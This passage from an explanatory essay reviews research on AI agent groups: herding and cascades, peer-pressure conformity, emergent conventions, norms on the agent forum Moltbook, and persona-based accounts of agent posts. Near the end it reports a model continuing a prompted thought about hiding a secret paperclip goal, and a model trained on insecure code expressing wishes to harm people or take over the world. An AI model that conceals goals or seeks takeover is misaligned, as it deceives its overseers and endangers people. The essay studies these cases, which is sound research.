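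Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and the result is more moderate. Models that reason before answering were on average only modestly less predictable than people. Three of them, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions.

The human data also come from a different task. Music Lab's visitors listened to real recordings, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs for themselves. The agents read lyrics, always sampled four, and recommended songs to others. In the human version of weak influence, the songs appeared in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark, and say that people would need to do the agents' task before anyone could attribute the difference to their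 being human.

But part of this mismatch probably makes the models look better than they should. People given a list mostly choose from near the top, whatever is there, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. When Music Lab sorted songs by popularity, some of the apparent crowd-following was probably people not scrolling down. For the models, most of the effect came from the counts, which changed every model's choices even when the list was in random order.

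#### Do cascades correct themselves?

A bad start matters less if better songs catch up later. Hashemi and colleagues split each influenced world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and checked how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds, with the average correlation rising from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, with an average change near zero under strong influence. The researchers acknowledge that a longer run might have brought a correction, but there was little sign of one within 720 agents.

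A song's share among the first 30 agents in a world often predicted its share among later agents. This table compares two correlations under strong influence. The first is between a song's final share and its share in the independent world, and the second is between its share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents.

| Population | Match with independent world | Match with first 30 |
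|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, is the clearest case of a runaway cascade. Its later agents almost exactly reproduced the shares set by the first 30, and those shares had little to do with what the model preferred on its own. GPT-5's two figures are harder to interpret because both are high. Its first 30 agents may have predicted the rest partly because all the agents shared the same tastes. Repeating the calculation in the independent world would show how well the first 30 agents predict the rest without any influence.

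The cascades also depended on how many songs each agent could read. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Agents can't recommend songs they haven't opened, so when they open only a few, the early leaders face less competition. Making word choices less random in the eight non-reasoning models raised their average divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

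### Does capability make herding better or worse?

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether more capable models conform more. In the letter experiment, more capable models followed the majority more closely. In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general index of ability diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second was just short of statistical significance.

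The tasks probably explain the difference. The only useful information about k and z is how many agents chose each, and a more capable model reads those counts more accurately. A song also has lyrics, and a more capable model may give them more weight. On this account, better models make better use of whatever information the task contains, rather than having a fixed tendency to conform or resist.

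The evidence suggests that reasoning reduces herding, but it is not conclusive. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. But the reasoning models were also newer and more capable on average, with a mean score of 32 on the index compared with 11 for the non-reasoning models. GPT-5 nano reasons before answering but herded about as much as the non-reasoning models. Running one model with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

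### Groups stuck on the wrong side

Following the crowd is harmless when the choice is between two letters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as "gun ownership as a right" and "gun control for public safety", and a few trivial pairs, such as tea and coffee. They tested nine models, mostly in groups of 50.

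A model usually prefers one of these opinions, so the formula needs another term. The average form becomes

new lead = tanh(force × (old lead + bias)),

where a positive bias means a preference for the first opinion. Suppose the force is 2 and the bias is 0.1. A group that starts evenly split moves toward the opinion its members prefer. But if 95 percent start with the other opinion, the lead is −0.90, and it then goes to −0.92 and −0.93 and stays there. Every agent leans toward the first opinion, and nearly all of them support the second. With a bias of 0.4, the group escapes. Its lead goes from −0.90 to −0.76, −0.62, −0.41 and −0.02, and then jumps to 0.64. For a force of 2, the boundary between being trapped and escaping is a bias of about 0.27.

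The agents behaved much as this predicts. When Google's Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved toward self-identification, but groups that started with 90 percent on biological sex classification stayed with it in almost every run. The preference for "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" was strong enough that groups returned to renewable energy from any starting split. The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a small Gemini model, and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

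A group also stays trapped if agents that never change their minds push it across the boundary and then leave. The remaining agents don't remember them but still see the majority they created.

The researchers call these states misaligned and conclude that testing agents one at a time doesn't guarantee that they will be safe in groups. The mechanism supports that conclusion, but "misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This poses little danger when the choice is between tea and coffee, and for several of the political pairs people disagree about which outcome would be bad. The researchers also started most agents on the disfavored side, whereas groups that started evenly split generally followed their own preference. The experiment shows that a bad majority can sustain itself, but it doesn't show that good agents tend to form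 one.

The agents were also unusually easy to sway. They had no memory, couldn't see their own previous opinion, and had no arguments to consider. All nine models either lacked a reasoning mode or ran with it off or at its minimum. Since reasoning models generally herded less in the song experiment, the percentages might be lower with reasoning on. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because capable models follow majorities more closely. The song experiment gives some reason to doubt this, at least when a model has evidence besides the count.

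### Can a model filter out bad peer pressure?

When questions have correct answers, researchers can distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model answers a question alone, sees the answers of six simulated peers, and answers again. Hashemi and colleagues report that a wrong consensus does more harm than a right consensus does good. An obvious remedy would be a filter that lets a model accept good corrections and reject bad ones.

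Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that such a filter is hard to build because changing an answer is harmful only if the first answer was right. To block harmful changes and allow helpful ones, the filter has to determine whether the first answer was right, which is what was in doubt to begin with. In one of Hu's examples, a small model correctly says that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switches when all three peers say the reverse. A filter could block that switch only if it could determine that heat moves from warm things to cold ones.

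The argument is true almost by definition, so what matters is how well models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Hu measured this using the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to their answers, and their internal activity. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reading the model's explanation for changing its answer didn't help, at 46 percent. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to raise or lower their confidence in their first answers. This changed how often they switched, but harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together.

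Groups show the same weakness. Hu had agents answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly while seeing how the others had answered. On a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71 to 100 percent of the time, while those that started mostly wrong did so at most 32 percent of the time. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups that mixed different models scored 60 to 66 percent, while their best member alone scored 71 to 77 percent. Hu estimates that a filter would need to rank right answers above wrong ones about 96 percent of the time to prevent these collapses.

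Hu's models were fairly small open ones, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at recognizing when they are right. In the main tests, peers shared only their votes and sometimes their confidence levels, not their reasons. Reasons seem to make a difference. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports on more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. On the mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate, and agents with the right answer influenced the others most. A correct argument, unlike a vote, gives the other agents something to check. On the political statements, where there was nothing comparable to check, discussion often moved the group's opinions to the political right.

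This is consistent with Hu's advice to add information before an agent changes its answer instead of filtering the changes afterward. Even a little disagreement among peers helps, since models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers gave mixed answers.

### When following the count makes sense

An agent can have good reason to change its mind. Psychologists distinguish between informational conformity, which treats other people's choices as evidence, and normative conformity, which is going along for social reasons. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports both in models. Models followed their peers more when told that the peers had extra information, and some also did so when the vote was made public. Llama 3.1 8B showed little of either kind of conformity, which is consistent with De Marzo,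 Bellina and colleagues' finding that groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck on the gender question.

A model can conform without caring what others think of it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that larger groups were more persuasive, but that labeling the group as experts mattered more than its size. The paper interprets this as a learned habit of treating expertise as evidence, since the models faced no social penalty for disagreeing. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in peer-pressure tests doesn't depend on having a speaker. If so, much of it may come from the answer simply appearing in the context.

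Following others can also be the correct response to the evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a design in which the correct response can be calculated. Each agent gets a private clue, such as a symptom that points to appendicitis two times in three, and sees the diagnoses of up to three clinicians who are each right two times in three. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, the agent's clue points to appendicitis, and two clinicians have independently chosen the other diagnosis. The clue favors appendicitis by 2 to 1, but the clinicians' agreement favors the alternative by 4 to 1, so the agent should follow the clinicians because they are twice as likely to be right.

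A cascade can settle on the wrong answer even when every agent chooses sensibly. If agents decide in turn, the first two will both have misleading clues one time in nine. The third should then follow them even if its own clue is good, and so should everyone after it. By the hundredth agent, the count looks like overwhelming evidence, but it contains only two independent judgments. None of the agents has made a mistake in reasoning, except perhaps by treating every earlier choice as independent evidence.

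Following the crowd may be reasonable in the song experiment. Agents choose which lyrics to read from the titles alone, and a title reveals so little that the popularity count may be the best guide available. They are then asked whether they would recommend the song "to others", which makes other agents' opinions relevant. An agent also loses nothing by going along, since nothing depends on its answer. It would help to record separately how often agents picked popular titles and how often they recommended a song after reading its lyrics. If popularity still had a strong influence after they read the lyrics, that would look more like herding at the expense of judgment.

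But the count was weaker evidence than it appeared, because every agent in a world ran on the same model. The 700 agents differed only in their ages, countries and favorite genres, so they were closer to one listener asked 700 times than to 700 separate listeners. Copies of a model tend to repeat its blind spots, so they are less able to correct one another than a crowd of different people is. Hashemi and colleagues note that mixed groups remain to be tested, and results from Hu's mixed groups suggest that combining models doesn't automatically solve the problem.

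Agents that share a model can also make the same choice without copying one another. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) uses the minority game, in which each agent picks one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Its "herding" benchmark describes agents that all react to the same signal without considering that the others will do the same, so they would all end up on the losing side.

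## Do agents form norms of their own?

Agents that follow a majority end up making the same choice, but a shared choice isn't necessarily a rule. Reports about agent societies often use "norm" for copied wording, conventions, and norms in the strict sense, each of which needs different evidence.

### Copied wording, conventions and norms

To test whether an agent copied wording from its feed, a researcher can give the same agent a feed without that wording. If the agent still writes it, the wording probably came from its training, its instructions or a script.

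A convention is an arbitrary regularity that members follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left. Researchers can test for conventions by starting several similar groups. If some groups end up on the left and others on the right, and a member who moves between groups changes sides, the groups have conventions.

A norm is a regular behavior that group members enforce by correcting or punishing anyone who departs from it. A researcher can test for one by blocking the correction and seeing whether the behavior stops. People might stop queuing if nobody ever objected to queue-jumping, but they would still wear coats in winter. The test can miss a norm that people still follow out of habit after the objections have stopped, so the group's history matters too.

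*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) combines these ideas in a definition adapted from research on animals. The definition doesn't depend on what a group's members think. A pattern is a norm if behavior becomes more uniform, the uniformity depends on members being able to reward or punish one another, and similar groups can settle on different patterns. Animals that all drink at the only water hole for miles don't have a norm, because the landscape explains their behavior. Trading firms that compete to be fastest put pressure on one another, but they don't have a norm either, because every market of that design ends in the same race. Sharecropping in India shows the variety that the definition requires. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village used the same shares to divide the harvest between landowner and laborer, but similar villages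 used different shares.

Under this definition, a convention in a game counts as a norm if players lose points when their choices don't match. The stricter sense, in which members correct a breach, matters more on a forum, which has no such score.

### The naming game

The best evidence that agents can form conventions comes from an experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the standard version, 24 agents all run the same model. At each step, software picks two agents at random and gives each a list of ten letters, reshuffled every time. Each agent names one letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

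The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, each of whom wants to maximize its own points. It doesn't mention a larger group, and agents get no reward for agreement across the group. An agent sees only its own last five turns, including its partners' choices and the points it won or lost. Its next partner is usually a different agent with a different history.

At first, few pairs matched. Several letters gained ground for a while, and then one took over. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about population round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Fifteen rounds would be 360 pairings, or 30 turns per agent, if each round has as many pairings as agents, as in the team's later work. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds. Groups that could choose from the whole alphabet agreed on A, but that is weak evidence of a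 convention because single agents already strongly preferred it.

#### A bias that appears only in groups

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, which would be unlikely if all were equally attractive. To find out why, the researchers used a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time, but the groups' choices were much less evenly split.

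| Model | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias is clear in the three Llama models. Claude's result could be chance, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

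The researchers traced how the bias develops in Llama 3.1. On its first turn, an agent chose M over Q 50.8 percent of the time. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so second choices were still about even. On the third turn, an agent that had played M and then Q, with a mismatch each time, returned to M 85 percent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also with two mismatches, returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. As a result, 56 percent of third choices were M. Agents then met M more often, which made them more likely to choose it.

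In a sense, this bias belongs to the individual agent, because a single agent given the right history would show it. But a test of agents with empty memories would miss it, and only play between agents produces the histories that trigger it. The bias doesn't require assistant training, since a version of Llama 3.1 without that training developed a similar one by its second turn.

#### Overturning a convention

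The researchers also tested how stable a convention is. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The last two columns of the table show how many committed agents were needed to convert the whole group.

In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn a convention. Among the models tested, the share needed ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the convention Q without any committed agents but needed ten to abandon M, so the threshold depends on the convention as well as the model. The Llama 3 figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three turns.

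#### Why large groups become predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined much larger groups in a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then simulated agents with those probabilities. They tested eleven word pairs with four models.

Interaction sometimes reversed the agents' individual preferences. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups running different models also settled on different words when the models' individual preferences were nearly the same. Given "her" and "his", groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

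The winning word became more predictable as groups grew. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", "African" won 63 percent of runs in the smallest groups shown and every run in the largest. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Large groups are more predictable because chance averages out. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with 51 percent probability. Leaving aside ties, M will have the early lead in about 55 percent of groups of 24, but in about 98 percent of groups of 10,000. If agents then copy the choices they encounter, the option that leads early usually wins.

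Anagnou and Salge point out that such a pattern stops being a norm by their definition once the group is large enough, because similar groups no longer settle on different words. Likewise, small groups running one model may have real conventions, but a very large group running that model only reaches the result its preferences had already determined.

### Were the models remembering the experiment?

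The main objection to the naming game is that models may have read about it. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, the sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether they resembled any known theory. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice after a match, but fewer predicted that the group would converge. GPT-4.1 recognized a coordination game but not the naming game specifically.

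*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* reports that models, when asked whether they were playing against one player or a population, always answered one player. A model that believed this would have reason to stay with the first letter that produced a match, but if every agent did so, different pairs would get stuck on different letters.

Simple arithmetic supports the reply on this point. Suppose every agent repeats its letter after a match and copies its partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, they swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes and a divided group never agrees. Agreement must therefore depend on how the agents respond to longer, mixed histories, which the textbook advice to repeat a successful choice doesn't cover.

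The reply also argues, less convincingly, that committed minorities couldn't overturn a convention if the models were following a memorized script. An agent that gives weight to what its recent partners played will eventually adopt the choice of partners who never change theirs, and a model could have learned that habit from its training text. Even if it did, the group's agreement would still come from interaction.

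Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agreement almost automatic, because agents keep only the choice that last produced a match. The experimenters reply that this rule is a standard part of the game. The rule seems to have restricted the models very little. When a Llama 3.1 agent had one match followed by one mismatch, it abandoned the letter that had matched between 84 and 94 percent of the time.

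#### A test with shuffled names

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with twelve small open models. Ten usually formed a convention, and six did so as quickly as the measure could detect. Full records survived for five of those six, and in each of them the first twenty pairs all matched on the first name in the list. The models seemed to be recalling the result instead of negotiating.

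But in this version, every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, agents running each of the five models still agreed, but they took 75 to 129 pairings instead of 50. Agents running another model agreed in only two of three runs. The agents now had to negotiate somewhat, though each model still favored a particular name. Much of this agreement therefore came from a preference the agents shared through training, and the rest came from their interaction.

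The list order can't explain the original result, because Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters from the start. They also left A out of the ten-letter list.

Two other findings from Bin Tareaf make it less likely that recall of the published experiments fully explains the models' behavior. A model's ability to name an experiment did not predict how it behaved. If the models were reproducing the human results, their thresholds for committed minorities should also have been near the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Of the seven models whose thresholds Bin Tareaf could estimate, two were at 20 percent and five were at 30 percent or more.

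Models may rely more on recall in games with a well-known human result. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other can refuse it, usually leaving both with nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse anything lower. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This is close to the human pattern, but refusing would have given it more points. The naming game has no comparable human result, because no letter is known as the right answer.

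### Does punishment support cooperation?

Conventions in the naming game need little enforcement, since a player who breaks one immediately loses points. Enforcement matters more when agents can gain by breaking a rule. In one of Bin Tareaf's other games, four agents receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every member, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. In one version, agents can also spend points to take points away from others.

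The option to punish raises contributions among people, but among the agents it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the starting points. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs, and the models that spent the most on it had the largest falls. The punishment did not support a norm of contributing.

Other experiments have had better results. Anagnou and Salge describe one by Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in which agents decided how much to give one another and the more successful half passed on advice to the next generation. Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but fell among GPT-4o agents. When Claude agents could also spend resources to punish others, they punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than without that option.

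Anagnou and Salge note that the researchers in such experiments decide what is at stake, usually by telling agents to maximize points. The results show that some agents can maintain norms under those conditions, but not which norms they would form if researchers did not decide what was at stake. Moltbook could provide better evidence on this because nobody gives all its agents a common goal.

### House styles and complaints on Moltbook

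In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 Moltbook agents from 27 January to 28 February. They took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, sorted each submolt's posts into clusters by meaning, and gave a language model the ten most typical posts from each cluster. The model found a clear norm in 406 of the 861 clusters. Of the 189 submolts, 130 (69 percent) had at least one cluster with a clear norm.

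This is reasonable evidence that many submolts have recognizable templates, but not that their members converged on them. Clustering puts similar posts together, so ten typical posts from a cluster are bound to look alike. Shuffling posts among submolts and repeating the analysis would show how much of the result comes from the method. The 57 percent of all posts that were token-minting commands in a fixed format are also a problem, because a script can fill a submolt with them without any agent adapting to the community.

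The data also make it hard to distinguish adaptation from selection. About 86 percent of agents were active in only one submolt, so a submolt's style may be the style of the agents that happened to post there. If an agent active in several submolts used a different format in each, that would be good evidence that it was adapting to what it saw there.

#### Complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues looked for evidence of enforcement in 160 submolts that were not about cryptocurrency. They found 886 posts discussing the minting commands and classed 305 as complaints. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the commands. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had received the commands and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any. The researchers interpret the complaints in the second group as enforcement across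 community boundaries.

The posts show agents objecting to spam, but enforcement would also require those objections to change what others do. Feng and colleagues did not measure this, and scripts that never read replies would not have responded to the complaints. The complaints in unaffected submolts may not have been meant to protect another community, since an agent can encounter spam elsewhere on the site and complain about it wherever it usually posts.

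#### Warnings about risky instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied posts in which agents told other agents to do something. Such posts were common, and the potentially risky ones were more likely to receive replies warning against unsafe behavior. They interpret this pattern as an early form of social regulation without central moderators.

The warnings are more like enforcement than general complaints are, because they respond directly to a specific post. But companies train models to warn about unsafe instructions, so an agent might give the same warning even if it had never seen another agent do so. Researchers could test this by showing the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook and comparing how often they object. If the rates were similar, the warnings would reflect shared training rather than a norm formed on the site.

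It is also unclear whether the warnings worked. Manik and Wang suggest that future studies use records of what agents executed, which could show whether agents that read a warning were less likely to follow the instruction. Anagnou and Salge caution that an agent may apologize for breaking a rule and promise to change without changing its behavior, so researchers should measure actions as well as words.

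### Do agents have a lasting effect on one another?

Feng and colleagues also conclude that upvotes encourage agents to post more. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60 percent among agents with the most karma and fell to about 35 percent toward the middle of the ranking.

Much of this difference could arise even if upvotes had no effect. If an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its posts, then on average 33 percent of the posts by an agent with three posts will come after its top post, compared with 45 percent for an agent with ten and nearly 50 percent for one with hundreds. Agents with little karma probably had fewer posts, so their share should be lower. The 60 percent figure is too high to be explained this way, but it could come from top posts appearing early, when posts got more attention.

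The researchers also compared agents' posts with their written personas. After their most upvoted post, 71 percent of the 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their personas than before. But agents' posts drifted from their personas during the first week anyway, perhaps because many began by introducing themselves. To separate the effect of upvotes from this drift, the researchers could repeat the comparison with a randomly chosen post from each agent in place of the most upvoted one.

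Li and colleagues did use baselines of this kind in their study of socialization on Moltbook. They analyzed 290,251 posts up to 8 February, after removing any text that appeared more than 1,000 times. They compared the meanings of posts numerically and looked for lasting changes in three ways.

- Convergence: they compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Agents were about as likely to move away from the site's average as toward it.
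- Feedback: they divided an agent's posts into groups of, for example, ten and checked whether the next group was closer to the best-scoring posts than to the worst. If an agent's best posts were about security and its worst were about poetry, learning from votes should lead to more posts about security. The results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- Interaction: they compared, for example, the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the twenty it wrote afterward. On average, the later posts were no closer to the other agent's post than the earlier ones had been. The results were much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day.

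Li and colleagues also posted 45 questions asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only fifteen received comments, a low rate given that 81 percent of the posts in the study's data did. Of those fifteen, one received valid recommendations, and these did not agree with one another. An unanswered question doesn't show whether agents had shared reference points, so the evidence on that comes from only fifteen discussions.

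The study also covers less than two weeks, and an agent with twenty posts before a comment and twenty after it in that time was unusually active and may have been running a script. The measure of meaning is better at detecting a change of subject than the adoption of a single word. By 8 February, thousands of posts and comments contained *isnad*, the term that AI-Noon had introduced, but an agent could use it regularly without changing the average meaning of its posts much.

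#### How the findings fit together

The studies measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether Moltbook agents influence one another. Feng and colleagues studied templates, which show what posts in a community look like. Manik and Wang studied warnings, which show how agents respond to a particular post. Li and colleagues looked for lasting changes in an agent's posts after it had read something.

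An agent can adapt to a community without changing in a lasting way. Suppose it visits a submolt where every post begins with a status report. Those posts are in its context, so it begins its own post with one too. If it next visits a submolt full of essays, it writes an essay. Each community keeps its style because new visitors copy what they see, even if none of them remembers it later. The wiki agents that lasted about an hour produced uniform pages in much the same way.

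This explanation fits the templates but not every claim in the studies. Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues do disagree about feedback, and Li and colleagues' result is more convincing because they compared it with shuffled scores. The templates may also come more from scripts than from agents copying one another, especially since Li and colleagues removed the most repeated posts and Feng and colleagues did not.

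A researcher could test the explanation by showing each copy of an agent a feed from a different submolt, then showing them all the same neutral feed. If each copy adopted its submolt's style and lost it on the neutral feed, the influence would depend on what was in the context. If the styles persisted, the copies might have saved them in their memory files. Adding or removing other agents' objections to posts that broke the style would show whether it was also a norm.

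## Are the agents playing a part?

If agents copy the style of whatever forum they visit, they may copy its subjects and opinions too. According to the role-play reading, a language model continues whatever scene its context describes, because it learned to write by predicting human text. On Moltbook, the scene is a forum where machines talk and people watch. A model can take the content of its posts from decades of science fiction about machines in that situation, and the style from years of Reddit threads. A model that combines the two will post complaints about its human, questions about whether it is conscious and perhaps calls for an uprising. It can write all this without having a grievance and without any other agent having persuaded it of anything.

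This explanation relies only on the training text and the context, both of which certainly exist. It also explains why agents that have never exchanged messages write very similar posts.

### From simulators to the Assistant

A writer known as Janus set out this idea in *Simulators* (2022), shortly before ChatGPT was released. The essay is about models such as GPT-3, which had learned to predict text and little else. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. One model can write both a villain and the detective who catches him, and either can vanish when the scene changes. The model need not share the aims of either character, just as the laws of physics govern people with opposing aims but have no aims themselves.

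Janus also sees no evidence of an actor behind the characters. An agent that wanted to predict text well would have reason to make its text more predictable and to avoid being switched off. But prediction training doesn't reward such behavior, because the model's guesses never affect which text it sees next. On this view, a model can write a post about fearing deletion without having that fear.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots, comparing a chatbot to an improviser because it hasn't settled on a character in advance. Their example is twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only keeps its answers consistent with one another. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the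 same answers. A chatbot that can write the object down avoids this problem, so an agent's memory files may make its character more stable.

Both works mainly describe models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The blogger nostalgebraist set out the argument about the assistant's vague character in *the void* (2025). *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, summarizes the essay as saying that safety researchers first invented the helpful AI assistant as a kind of science fiction.

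*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more detailed account, in which a model first learns to write in the voices of many different people and fictional beings, called personas. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give the answer it contains.

Marks and colleagues give an example of how a model can draw on fiction. The researchers wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, in which it was being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of an aim that leads a machine to take over the world. The researchers find it very unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the model chose one that suited an AI character with a secret. The text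 they wrote had already given the character a secret goal, so the model only had to fill in what it was. Some of the manifestos on Moltbook may have a similar origin.

The researcher Alex Turner, quoted in a reply to *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, objects that talk of simulators can "often give a false sense of understanding". Marks and colleagues are unsure how much personas explain. The possibilities range from a model that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask to one that has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. We can't tell from a forum post which is right, because either kind of model could have written it.

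### How the scene reaches an agent

The most direct cue is the agent's character file. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) points out that an owner who wants an agent to found a religion can put all the details in that file, SOUL.md. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism says it happened "while I slept", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026). These could both be true, since a file written earlier still affects what an agent posts overnight. Other character files seem to contain a single joke. Captain Clawd talks like a pirate and OpenRabbi like a rabbi, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found both boring.

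The site also gives agents cues about what to write. Its slogan, which Li, Ma and colleagues quote as "the front page of the agent internet", adapts Reddit's. Willison writes that the installation file mentions forums called m/todayilearned and m/blesstheirhearts. The name m/todayilearned copies that of one of Reddit's largest forums. "Bless their hearts" is a fond or condescending remark about someone's failings, so the other name encourages stories about the agents' owners. An agent therefore has a format and a likely subject before it reads its first post.

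Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot's initial description is necessarily brief and that the conversation extends or overwrites it. An agent with a plain character file may therefore take most of its role from the first few posts it reads in the feed.

Moltbook's imitators offer a rough test of how much a site's label affects agents' behavior. Agents and their owners soon built AgentChan, modeled on the abusive message board 4chan, and MoltHub, whose name parodies a pornography site. Alexander found that agents on AgentChan used 4chan's formatting correctly but weren't especially offensive, and agents on MoltHub weren't especially pornographic. These are impressions rather than counts, and different owners may have sent agents to each site. But they suggest that a label can change how agents format their posts without overriding the Assistant's usual restraint.

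### The same agent under two labels

In an invented example, an agent has spent the day repairing its owner's backups, which failed for three nights because a password had expired. Its program now prompts it to post something it has learned.

If the context describes the site as a forum about computer maintenance, the agent might write: "Backups failed silently for three nights after a password expired. I added an alert for passwords that are about to expire."

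If the context describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that humans are welcome to observe, a language model might write, "For three nights I told my human that all was well, and it wasn't. I have no memory of those nights. Was that even me?"

Both posts report the same events, but people would share only the second as evidence about machine minds.

Several weak cues can together make a large difference to which character a model writes as. Suppose the odds that it writes as a brooding machine from fiction, rather than as a working assistant, start at 1 to 99. If the Moltbook label multiplies those odds by 20, they become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. If a feed full of posts about lost memory multiplies them by another 10, the probability rises to 67 percent. A character file that describes a tax accountant might then divide the odds by 50, bringing the probability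 down to 4 percent.

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, to made-up numbers. It treats the cues as independent, but a site for AI agents is likely to have posts about lost memory anyway, so those posts add less than the calculation implies. The cues can still change the character even if no one asks for a brooding machine.

### Experiments that change the role

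The best experiments on persona and framing involve individual models rather than forums. In one of several that Marks and colleagues summarize, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests, and the model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The likely reason is that an explicit request changes the character that the code suggests, from a malicious or incompetent one to an obedient one.

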